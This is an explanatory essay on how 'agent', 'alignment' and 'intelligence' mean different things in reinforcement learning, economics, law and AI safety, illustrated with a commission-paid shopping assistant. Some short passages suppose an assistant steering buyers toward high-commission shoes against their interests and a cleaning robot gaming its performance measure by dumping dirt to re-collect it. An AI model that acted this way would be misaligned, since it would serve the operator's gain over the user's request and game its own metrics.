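# What "agent", "alignment" and "intelligence" mean in different fields, and the confusion this has caused

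## Ambiguous words and mistaken inferences

Reinforcement learning, economics, agent-based simulation, organizational research and AI safety each use at least one of the words "agent", "alignment" and "intelligence" as a technical term, with meanings chosen for the field's own purposes. Researchers in all of these fields now have reason to write about the same products, because companies sell software built on large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) that can shop, book and pay on a customer's behalf. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that loose use of "agent" already makes AI research harder to evaluate and reproduce, and that it will cause problems in policy. Listing the word's different meanings isn't enough to show that it has these effects, since most common words have several meanings and people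 usually understand each other anyway.

### One purchase in five vocabularies

Suppose a buyer tells a software assistant to order running shoes for no more than $100. The assistant can open product pages, compare them and pay. The shopping platform pays the assistant's operator a commission on each of its sales. A shop outside the platform pays no commission but has a pair that would suit the buyer better.

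The shoe case is close to what existing products do. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can build a cart automatically and make routine purchases, as *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) notes. That paper models a platform that hosts two products and earns commission on them, while a third is sold elsewhere. An AI shopper that can reach the third product gives consumers more choice, but the platform may lose its commission. In the shoe case, the platform shares its commission with the operator, so the assistant also has a conflict of interest.

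There is also some evidence that steering works. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. They found that active persuasion in conversation made people much more likely to pick randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar, the two groups did not differ significantly, so it is less clear that the persuasion left anyone worse off.

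Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A researcher in this field would call the part of the system that selects the next action the "agent" and everything else, including the buyer, the "environment". If the operator counts commissions in the reward during training, the agent will tend to learn to collect them, and it will still be working properly as an agent in this sense.

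To an economist, the buyer, the shoe shop, the platform and the operator are all agents because each makes decisions. Economists and lawyers also use the word for someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal. In that sense, the commission raises the question of whose agent the assistant is.

Agent-based simulation is a method in which researchers program a population of separate units, each with its own rules, and watch what the population does as a whole. These units are called agents, but they don't need to work for anybody. A simulated shopper might have only one rule, such as buying the cheapest pair under the limit, and a modeller could run ten thousand of these shoppers to see how commissions affect prices.

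In organizational research, "alignment" usually means the fit between a firm's strategy and its structure, staff or technology. If the platform's strategy is to earn its money from commissions, an assistant that brings in commissions is well aligned, whether or not it serves the buyer.

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They tend to call a system an "agent" only if its behaviour is best explained by goals that it pursues as circumstances change. By "alignment" they mean getting an AI system to act on the goals or values that people intended. A shopping assistant that comes to favour high-commission shoes is a minor example of misalignment if the standard is the buyer's intentions, but it may be aligned if the standard is the operator's. Companies that sell such assistants often use "agent" to mean the whole product, which is a language model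 that chooses its own steps and uses tools in a loop.

Even papers on the same topic can use "alignment" in different senses. The subtitle of *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) refers to "buyer-aligned" advice, meaning advice that serves the buyer. The paper argues that a general-purpose assistant should not double as a merchant's "commission engine", and that brands wanting to sell through AI should use a separate agent with an openly commercial role. The subtitle of *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that operate web shops, refers to "incentive-misaligned environments", meaning ones where the marketplace's interests differ from the shopper's. In each task, the site promotes a random set of products that never includes the best one for the user. An assistant could therefore be fully aligned in the sense of *ChatGPT Can't Sell* while working in a marketplace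 that is misaligned in the sense of *CAVEAT*. Both papers explain what they mean, so a reader of either is unlikely to be misled.

"Intelligence" can mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one happens to have, or general intelligence, ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can do. An assistant that reliably finds a good pair for $80 has instrumental intelligence, and so does one that reliably extracts the largest commission from the same buyer. To have general intelligence, the assistant would also need to be able to do tasks like drafting a contract or planning an experiment. A price-comparison tool might do very well at its one goal and have almost no general intelligence.

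### Polysemy and equivocation

Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several related senses. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, contrasts this with homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Liu reports a common view that most nouns, verbs and adjectives are polysemous. "Chicken", for example, names both a bird and its meat, usually without causing confusion. "Agent" fits the definition of polysemy well, since its uses, including the one in chemistry, all relate to acting or producing an effect.

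Context usually makes clear which sense a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that a sentence can be ambiguous in theory without leaving anyone unsure what the speaker meant. Bent's leading example may be similarly harmless. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agent" in their titles, but one linked language models in a hierarchy to reach medical decisions, while the other used reinforcement learning to train agents for open-ended tasks such as hide and seek. Bent grants that researchers may be able to distinguish the senses, and worries more about people outside the field.

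Equivocation is a different matter. Here the meaning of a word shifts inside one argument, and the conclusion no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: death is the end of life, happiness is also the end of life, and therefore death is happiness. "End" means a stopping point in one premise and a purpose in the other. The shoe case yields an argument of the same shape, with a more respectable appearance:

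1. Every agent owes a duty of loyalty.
2. The shopping assistant is an agent.
3. So the shopping assistant owes a duty of loyalty.

The first line is plausible because in law an agent is someone who acts for a principal. The second is plausible because software companies call their products agents. When both senses are written out, the first line becomes "everyone who acts for a principal owes loyalty" and the second becomes "the assistant is a language model using tools in a loop", and it no longer follows that the assistant owes loyalty.

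A defender of an argument that contains an ambiguous word might reply that the argument is valid if the word keeps one sense throughout. *On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003) builds a test from this reply, which is whether there is a single sense that leaves every premise with support. A biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly, uses an ambiguous word twice without error, because the teacher has reasons for both premises when "bat" means the animal. If the second premise is changed to "bats have handles", the argument is still valid when "bat" keeps one sense, but it fails because no single sense leaves both premises with support.

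Stoneham concludes that equivocation is a flaw in someone's reasons and not in the logic, while the encyclopedia treats it as an inference that does not follow. In practice, both accounts describe the same mistake. When a word changes meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion does not follow, and keeping the meaning constant makes it follow only from a premise that nobody has supported. If "agent" means "language model using tools" throughout the shoe argument, line 1 becomes the claim that every such program owes loyalty, which needs its own argument. If it means "someone who acts for a principal", line 2 is open to question, because the operator may be the one acting for the buyer, with the software as its instrument.

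Stoneham's test also shows how to answer the charge. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to line 3, that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law. Its argument is that loyalty in agency law partly means the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal. A company could divert some of that benefit by giving the assistant secret instructions that conflict with the user's. One may dispute this as a proposal for how to build software, but the argument does not depend on lawyers and engineers happening to use the same word.

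Readers are most likely to miss a shift in a word's meaning when the two senses are closely related. Few people confuse a river bank with a bank that holds money. Liu cites experiments in which the unrelated meanings of a homonym inhibited one another in people's minds, while the related senses of a polysemous word often made one another easier to access. This may help explain why a shift from one sense of "agent" to another is hard to notice, although the experiments tested how people process words, not how well they detect bad arguments.

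Ambiguity can also make people argue when they agree on the facts. Two people might argue over whether the shopping assistant is aligned because one means aligned with the platform's strategy and the other means aligned with the buyer's request. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word, or splitting it into "aligned-1" and "aligned-2", and then looking for what the two still disagree about. If both accept that the assistant raises commission revenue and that it passed over the better shoes, the dispute was verbal. If one denies that the commission affected the choice, a factual dispute remains, and the assistant's purchase records could help settle it.

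### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists, who often measure things that can't be observed directly, have their own names for mistakes of this kind. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental measurement and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley in 1927. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which he thought were two labels for the same phenomenon.

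Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, point to two personality scales that are both labelled "orderliness". One includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", which sound like spontaneity and untidiness. The same statement can also be used to measure traits with different names. "I finish whatever I begin", for example, can measure "grit" or "conscientiousness". Wulff and Mata also cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's test database, most of them rarely used.

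*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* examines two standard tests that are both meant to measure reading comprehension. In two earlier studies of average-to-very-skilled readers, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.21 and 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A reviewer who pools findings from both tests under the heading "reading comprehension" may be averaging over different skills.

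A researcher can commit either fallacy without stating an argument, just by sorting the literature. Filing a study of strategic fit in firms and a study of a language model's values together under "alignment" would be a jingle. The commission in the shoe case may be an example of a jangle, since an economist might call it a conflict of interest and an AI safety researcher might call it misalignment. If they are describing the same problem, each may overlook remedies that the other's field has already worked out. But similar descriptions do not prove that the problems are the same. Wulff and Mata warn that a person's reported stress and hormonal stress response are related but may still be distinct, and the same caution applies to conflicts of interest in people and misaligned goals in machines.

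*Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have paid more attention to jangles than to jingles, partly because standard statistical tools are good at detecting redundant measures. For "agent", "alignment" and "intelligence", jingles seem the more likely problem.

### What counts as damage

Ambiguity damages an argument if the argument fails once each ambiguous word is given a single meaning. To test this, one can number the premises, replace the ambiguous word with a definition, and check whether each premise still has support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use numbered premises in this way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find that writers on both sides treat "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk as interchangeable. But when they reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, one of the weak points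 they identify would remain even with clearer terms, because they see no evidence that such talk caused the rise in AI investment.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and then compared optimists with pessimists. Definitions accounted for only about 4% of the root disagreements on existential risk, compared with 40.1% for causes and 25.7% for forecasts. Most of the rest concerned facts and values. This is another reason for caution about blaming disagreements on ambiguous words. However, the method looks for clashes between two speakers, so it can miss a speaker who shifts from one sense of "intelligence" to another within a single argument. Speakers also left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

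Inconsistent terminology can make a literature search miss relevant work or bury it among irrelevant results. For example, Koçak and colleagues abbreviate AI's risk to human social relationships as "S-risk", while many writers on AI safety use "s-risk" for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, so a search for the term can return both. A glance at an abstract is enough to tell them apart, but the problem is more serious when there are thousands of irrelevant results, or when the relevant paper uses a word that the searcher never thought to try. Reviews offer little protection, since Hanfstingl and colleagues conclude that current systematic reviews and meta-analyses fail to detect jingles (one term used for different things) or jangles (different terms used for the same thing).

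A word with no settled meaning does damage in a law, contract or other policy text when scope, duty or liability depends on it. Chalmers, who thinks many disputes about words are pointless, makes an exception for law and contracts because the choice of meaning there has consequences for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *Smith v. United States*, in which a man had offered to trade a gun for drugs and the Supreme Court had to decide whether he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. The Court held in 1993 that he had, but three justices objected that using a gun ordinarily means using it as a weapon. If a statute imposed duties on "agents" in consumer sales without saying whether the word covered software or only its operator, the outcome for the buyer of the shoes could likewise depend on how a court read the word.

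## "Agent" in reinforcement learning and computer science: whatever chooses the actions

In reinforcement learning, "agent" and "environment" are roles in a mathematical problem. The agent learns and selects actions, and the environment is what surrounds it. Sutton and Barto's classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In a footnote, they explain that they prefer "agent", "environment" and "action" to the engineers' terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because the first three are meaningful to more readers. That reason does not depend on the agent acting on someone's behalf or having a mind.

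### States, actions, rewards and returns

At each time step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, along with the next state, Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The environment follows a rule, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r after the agent takes action a in state s.

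These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property, and it requires the description of the state to include everything about the past that still matters for the future. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

The agent's goal is to maximize its expected return, which is the total reward over the long run. If the interaction has no natural end, that total may be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

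Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and -3 if its battery runs out during a search, because someone then has to rescue and recharge it. The textbook doesn't specify the other numbers, so suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1. Suppose also that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery drains it completely half the time.

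Write v(high) and v(low) for the expected discounted return from each state. If the robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, and γ = 0.9, then:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × v(high) + 0.5 × v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

Replacing v(low) with 0.9 × v(high) in the top line gives v(high) ≈ 13.8, and so v(low) ≈ 12.4. The same method works for the other policies that search on a high battery:

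| Action on a low battery | v(high) | v(low) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| Wait | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Recharge | 13.8 | 12.4 |

When the robot's battery is low, recharging is best even though it earns no immediate reward. If the discount factor γ falls to 0.5, waiting becomes better, with a return of 2.0 against 1.6 for recharging, because the cans the robot could collect after recharging count for less.

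### Why a robot's motors can fall outside the agent

The agent in this example is only the part that picks an action based on the battery level. The robot's arm and wheels belong to the environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. For example, a program can set the voltage on a motor, but how far the joint moves also depends on friction and load, so the voltage is the action and the motor is part of the environment. If the learner is an animal, its muscles, skeleton and sense organs are also outside the agent.

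The reward calculation is also outside the agent, even if it happens on a chip in the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the task would not be fixed if the agent could change the reward. (Whether a system trained in this way comes to want reward is a separate question.) By the same rule, the shopping assistant's environment includes the web pages, the payment system and the counting of commissions.

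One machine can therefore contain several agents. A high-level agent might choose where a robot goes, and that choice would be part of the state given to a lower-level agent that drives the wheels. Sutton and Barto also ask where the boundary between agent and environment should be when a person drives a car. The actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force on the tires, or choices of destination. They write that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a particular task determines the boundary.

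The choice of boundary can still affect theoretical results. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn Atari games from shrunken screen images. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as the agent's first step. The program behaves the same either way, but some theoretical guarantees about its performance differ.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and only one available action. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If merging them is counted as part of the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the merging is counted as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, with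 a squared error of 0.25. The guarantee then drops to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, although the learner still receives 0.5 on average. Jiang proposes an analysis that gives the same guarantee wherever the boundary is drawn. Leaving the boundary open causes a real problem for theorists' guarantees, but it doesn't affect anyone's understanding of what the program does.

### Why a thermostat can qualify

Some theorists drop both learning and reward from the definition. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function that takes the history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action. The paper treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) uses the same definition and notes that this definition ignores whatever mechanism produces the behavior.

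A thermostat easily counts as an agent. Its observation is the temperature, its actions are "heating on" and "heating off", and the function that maps one to the other might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Roli, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. An ordinary thermostat is not a learner in Sutton and Barto's sense. But a modeler could supply a reward, such as −1 for each minute that the room is too cold, and score the thermostat's rule in the same way as the robot's policies.

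This definition doesn't distinguish the agent from its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that an environment, like an agent, is a function from histories to outputs, so swapping actions and observations makes the environment the agent and the agent the environment. The room would then be the agent, and its temperatures would be its actions.

### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

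Outside reinforcement learning, the best-known definition in AI comes from another textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the 1995 edition, they call an agent rational if it does the right thing, which roughly means whatever will make it most successful. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a later edition, gives more exact definitions. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. It is rational if, for every possible sequence of perceptions, it selects the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given those perceptions and its built-in knowledge.

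The chapter defines rationality by what the agent knows when it acts, not by how the action turns out. A person who crosses an empty street to greet a friend acts rationally, even if a door falls off an airliner overhead and kills them.

The designer chooses the performance measure, and a poor choice produces poor behavior even from a perfectly rational agent. If the measure for a cleaning robot is the amount of dirt it picks up, the robot can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better measure would give points for a clean floor. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also separates the measure from the agent, by mathematically defining a utility function that is external to both the agent and its environment. The agent's program need not represent this function. Economists, by contrast, would usually say that the preferences belong to the agent.

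Russell and Norvig count a robot's motors among its actuators, which are part of the agent, while Sutton and Barto usually put them in the environment. Each textbook explains its own boundary, so a careful student should not be confused. Russell and Norvig also warn that the idea of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. For example, calling a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =" would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

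### Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong notions

People who build software usually want the word to rule more things out. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, found two general uses. In the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
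- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of shared language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Proactiveness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, as well as responding to events.

An ordinary thermostat is autonomous and reactive as Wooldridge and Jennings define those terms, but it isn't an agent under their definition because it exchanges no messages and takes no initiative. Definitions of "autonomy" also differ. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions. A thermostat that runs all winter without anyone touching it is autonomous for Wooldridge and Jennings, but has little or no autonomy for Russell and Norvig, because it never learns.

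In the strong notion, an agent has these four properties and its designers also describe or build it in terms that people usually apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. For example, in AGENT0, an experimental programming language by Yoav Shoham, a programmer gives each agent some capabilities, initial beliefs and commitments, plus rules for taking on new commitments. If an incoming message matches a rule's message condition and the agent's beliefs match its mental condition, the agent commits to the rule's action. A "belief" here is an entry that the program can check, so the language works whether or not the machine has a mind.

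It is easy to describe even a simple device in terms of beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent but pointless, because there is a simpler mechanical explanation. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms like belief and desire.

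They also reported a remark by Carl Hewitt, another computer scientist, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They thought disagreement over the definition need not matter while people were building useful applications, but warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse and confusing to researchers. They named no researcher whom the word had already misled. Agents were already attracting commercial excitement, and a consultancy had forecast that the industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Three decades later, Bent quoted their warning in arguing for a new definition.

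### What multi-agent systems research built

Social ability, the property a thermostat most obviously lacks, became the main concern of the field of multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous programs that interact, usually to solve a problem that none could solve alone. In *Multiagent Systems*, Sycara (1998) observed that internet agents at the time mostly retrieved and filtered information, and predicted that the next generation would need to coordinate as peers.

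One obstacle was that programs by different developers had no common language. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) describes a US-funded project, started around 1990, which concluded that agents needed a formal language for stating facts, an agreed vocabulary, and a language for messages. The message languages drew on speech act theory, the philosophical study of how people do things with words, such as asking, informing and promising. From 1996 a standards body called FIPA issued specifications for exchanging these messages.

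Agents with different owners may also have conflicting goals, which a shared language won't resolve. Researchers therefore worked on auctions, automated negotiation, and measures of trust and reputation that help an agent decide which others to deal with. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, list software platforms such as JADE and Jason among the results, and complain, as Botti does, that developers of LLM agents often overlook this work. Wooldridge and Jennings already cited applications in air-traffic control, power systems and steel processing.

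### The case for a thin definition

The thinner definition is still useful because it has a different purpose. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that never needs to randomize or change over time, and dynamic programming can find it. This result holds for both the can-collecting robot and another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a controller that sets the temperature and stirring rate in a vat of bacteria. If agents had to have beliefs and intentions, an engineer would need to decide whether the controller had any before using the result.

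Researchers also apply the idea to people. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) models a person's decisions in an experiment as a chain of functions. The modeled agent turns an observation into beliefs, then gives a value of 1 to each option whose corresponding belief is at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest. It picks an option with the highest value. Here "agent" means a hypothesis about how someone decides, which researchers can express as a probability for each choice.

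But researchers can learn very little about agents from this definition. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP, but none of the agent. Particular learning algorithms can't serve as that model, because each is only one example of what could be inside an agent. As a result, they write, the field struggles to define even basic families of agents precisely.

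### Sutton's common model

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, had proposed a way to fill in the agent. He argued that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share much of one model, and that differences in vocabulary hide this. The paper's own examples can be set side by side:

| | Decision-maker | Receives | Sends | Everything else |
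|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | organism | stimuli | responses | environment |
| Control theory | controller | state | control signals | plant |
| Common model | agent | observations | actions | world |

Sutton's agent has four components. Perception summarizes the interaction so far, a reactive policy uses that summary to choose an action, a value function estimates future reward, and a transition model predicts what different actions would lead to. Sutton includes only what many of the fields share, so he leaves out exploration, curiosity, and even one of his own favorite ideas, that agents set themselves subtasks.

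Some of the translations are exact. An engineer who minimizes costs solves the same problem as a researcher who maximizes rewards, with the signs reversed. Others are looser. Sutton lists "utility" as another name for reward, but later says that economists call value functions "utility functions". In the can-collecting example, a search earns an expected reward of 2, while the value of a high battery is 13.8. The paper tries to match up different words for the same thing (jangles), but a reader who used it as a dictionary could confuse reward with value because it links "utility" to both (a jingle).

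Sutton's model also excludes anything specific to other agents, so a rival bidder is treated as just another part of the world. That simplification is reasonable for a robot collecting cans, but researchers in multi-agent systems would have to add bargaining and coordination back, because both are central to their field.

Another limit is how goals are treated. Sutton writes that most disciplines now express an agent's goal as a sum of rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan describe a proof by Bowling and colleagues that, under certain assumptions about what goals are, such a sum can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked, so no such sum can represent the preferences of someone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared. Another axiom rules out some attitudes to risk.

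Sutton's model is therefore most useful for translating between different fields' terms for the signals that pass between a decision-maker and its world. Its account of what is inside the agent is more of a proposal. Sutton acknowledges that agreement on the four components is "not universal" and that few agents have all four in fully developed form.

### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

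Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, question whether there is a plain fact about which systems are agents. They start from four conditions, based largely on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that testing each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

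An observer chooses where to draw the boundary, as Jiang's example showed. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in a causal model. Goals are harder still, because one can describe any behavior as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Mathematically, any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. An observer therefore needs some further principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. A working thermostat changes its output with the temperature but never changes its rule, so an observer could count it as adaptive or not.

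The claim that these choices are arbitrary is the most disputable step, because some frames are more useful than others. Treating a chess program as trying to win helps predict its moves, while treating a rock as trying to roll downhill adds nothing to the physics. Abel and colleagues mention explanatory power as a possible way to choose between frames, but leave the question open. If a principle like this worked, agency would still be relative to a frame, but observers could not pick whichever frame they liked.

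Their supporting claims are also narrower than the conclusion may suggest. They hold that "many" systems count as adaptive in one frame but not in another, and that the choice of variables sometimes decides whether an agent is present. Some systems could still be classified the same way in every sensible frame, and a person may be one of them. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they have yet to define frames mathematically or prove the claim.

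Even the modest version is useful when people argue about whether a thermostat is an agent. Two researchers may agree on everything the device does but still disagree about its agency, because one counts any change in output as adaptation and the other requires the rule itself to change. Stating their frames will help them in a way that more measurements of the thermostat won't.

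## "Agent" in economics and law: a chooser with preferences, or someone who acts for another

In economics, an agent is any decision-maker that chooses what it most prefers from the options open to it. Economists give each agent its goals at the start, so they rarely need to ask whether something like a thermostat really has a goal. They also use "agent" as lawyers do, for someone who acts on behalf of another party. A couple selling their house are agents in the first sense. The real estate agent they hire is an agent in both senses, because she has preferences of her own and also acts for the couple.

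### Choosing within a budget

In the textbook case, the economic agent is a consumer who starts with some goods and can trade them at market prices. A utility function, u, gives a higher number to a bundle of goods that the consumer likes better. If e is the bundle the consumer starts with, p is the list of prices and x is the bundle the consumer ends up with, the consumer's problem is to:

maximize u(x), subject to p · x ≤ p · e

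The condition on the right means that the chosen bundle can't cost more than the starting bundle is worth. The preferences don't have to be selfish. A parent who spends everything on their children is still an economic agent, because the parent is acting on their own preferences.

An economic agent doesn't have to be a person. Foley's *The Strange History of the Economic Agent* (2002) notes that economists apply the term to an individual, a household, a firm or a nation, depending on the problem and what is convenient to model. Some models even split one person into several agents with conflicting preferences, for example to study people who plan to do one thing next year but want something else when the time comes.

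According to Foley, the actors in the theories of Adam Smith and David Ricardo were in effect social classes: workers, capitalists and landowners. Thrifty workers and spendthrift capitalists were aberrations that the theories could ignore. In the nineteenth century economists replaced these classes with the rational consumer, who may supply labor, own capital and own land all at once, and whose function is to choose. Psychologists have objected ever since that real people make systematic mistakes, even in experiments much simpler than a market.

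### One agent standing in for everyone

Macroeconomists often treat all consumers as a single "representative agent", whose choices are supposed to equal the total of everyone's choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this simplification is unjustified and often leads to wrong conclusions.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $20 a week for apples and bread. Ann always buys ten loaves before any apples, and Ben always buys ten apples before any bread. In the second week, the prices of apples and bread swap.

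| | Week 1: apple $1, loaf $2 | Week 2: apple $2, loaf $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 loaves | 5 apples, 10 loaves |
| Ben | 10 apples, 5 loaves | 10 apples |
| Total | 10 apples, 15 loaves | 15 apples, 10 loaves |

Ann and Ben each follow a consistent rule. But suppose one shopper with $40 each week had bought their combined totals. In week 1, this shopper bought 10 apples and 15 loaves, though 15 apples and 10 loaves would have cost only $35. In week 2, the shopper bought 15 apples and 10 loaves, though 10 apples and 15 loaves would have cost only $35. Nobody with stable preferences who wanted more of both goods would shop like this, so no representative agent fits Ann and Ben.

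Kirman describes results by Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel that prove the problem is general. Only three properties of individual demand are sure to survive when individual demands are added together: total demand doesn't jump as prices change, total spending matches total budgets, and only relative prices matter. These properties don't guarantee that the economy has a single equilibrium or that it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Modelling the economy as a single textbook consumer guarantees both, and Kirman thinks this is why macroeconomists do it.

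A representative agent that fits the totals may still mislead. Kirman cites a model of a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy stocks. The rule affects only some investors, so the representative agent that fitted the market beforehand no longer fits it afterwards, and an economist who used it to predict the rule's effect would be wrong. In a numerical example by Jerison, the representative agent prefers situation A to situation B while every person it represents prefers B to A. This can happen because the economist chooses the representative agent's preferences to reproduce total purchases, and preferences that do so need not reflect anyone's welfare.

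Later work supports Kirman. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv show that a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility functions. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of varied households and tried to explain its totals as the decisions of one household. To fit the totals, that household needed strange or unstable preferences, one of the problems Kirman had predicted.

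The representative agent is a device for calculating totals. Despite its name, it does not act on anyone's behalf, unlike a member of parliament. Kirman's objections concern how choices add up, so they would be just as strong if economists had called the device something else.

### Acting for a principal

In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross defines an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. In Ross's model, the two parties first agree on a fee that depends on a payoff, which the agent's act and luck together determine. The agent then chooses the act that maximizes the agent's own expected utility from the fee.

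In this model, the delegated agent and the principal are therefore both economic agents, so their interests can conflict. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define agency as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. They argue that if both parties maximize their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent won't always act in the principal's best interests.

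Jensen and Meckling use the term "agency costs" for the total of three things:

- **Monitoring:** what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent, for example through budget limits and operating rules.
- **Bonding:** what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, as when a manager hires an independent auditor to vouch for the accounts.
- **Residual loss:** what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the ones that would serve the principal best.

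They apply this to corporations, with the shareholders as principals and the manager as agent, but warn against treating the corporation itself as a person with motives. In their view a firm is a legal fiction that connects many contracts, and its behavior, like a market's, results from many people's conflicting aims. Economists also commonly call the firm itself an agent. The two uses seem contradictory, but they suit different questions. An economist studying the price of bread can usually treat a bakery as one agent that maximizes profit, but one studying how to pay the bakery's manager has to consider that the manager's interests may differ from the owners'.

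Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, extends the delegated sense much further. He calls a careless driver the agent and the injured person the principal, and he treats a polluter as the agent of society. He admits that this "may seem an odd use of language", since the driver isn't acting on the victim's behalf. But one party still chooses an action that affects the other, who can't fully observe it, so the same mathematics applies, with liability for damages in place of the fee.

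Arrow also separates the problem of hidden action from that of hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does. A patient, for example, can't tell how diligent a doctor has been. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but doesn't know what the agent knew. A factory manager may meet a production target while concealing that the factory could produce far more.

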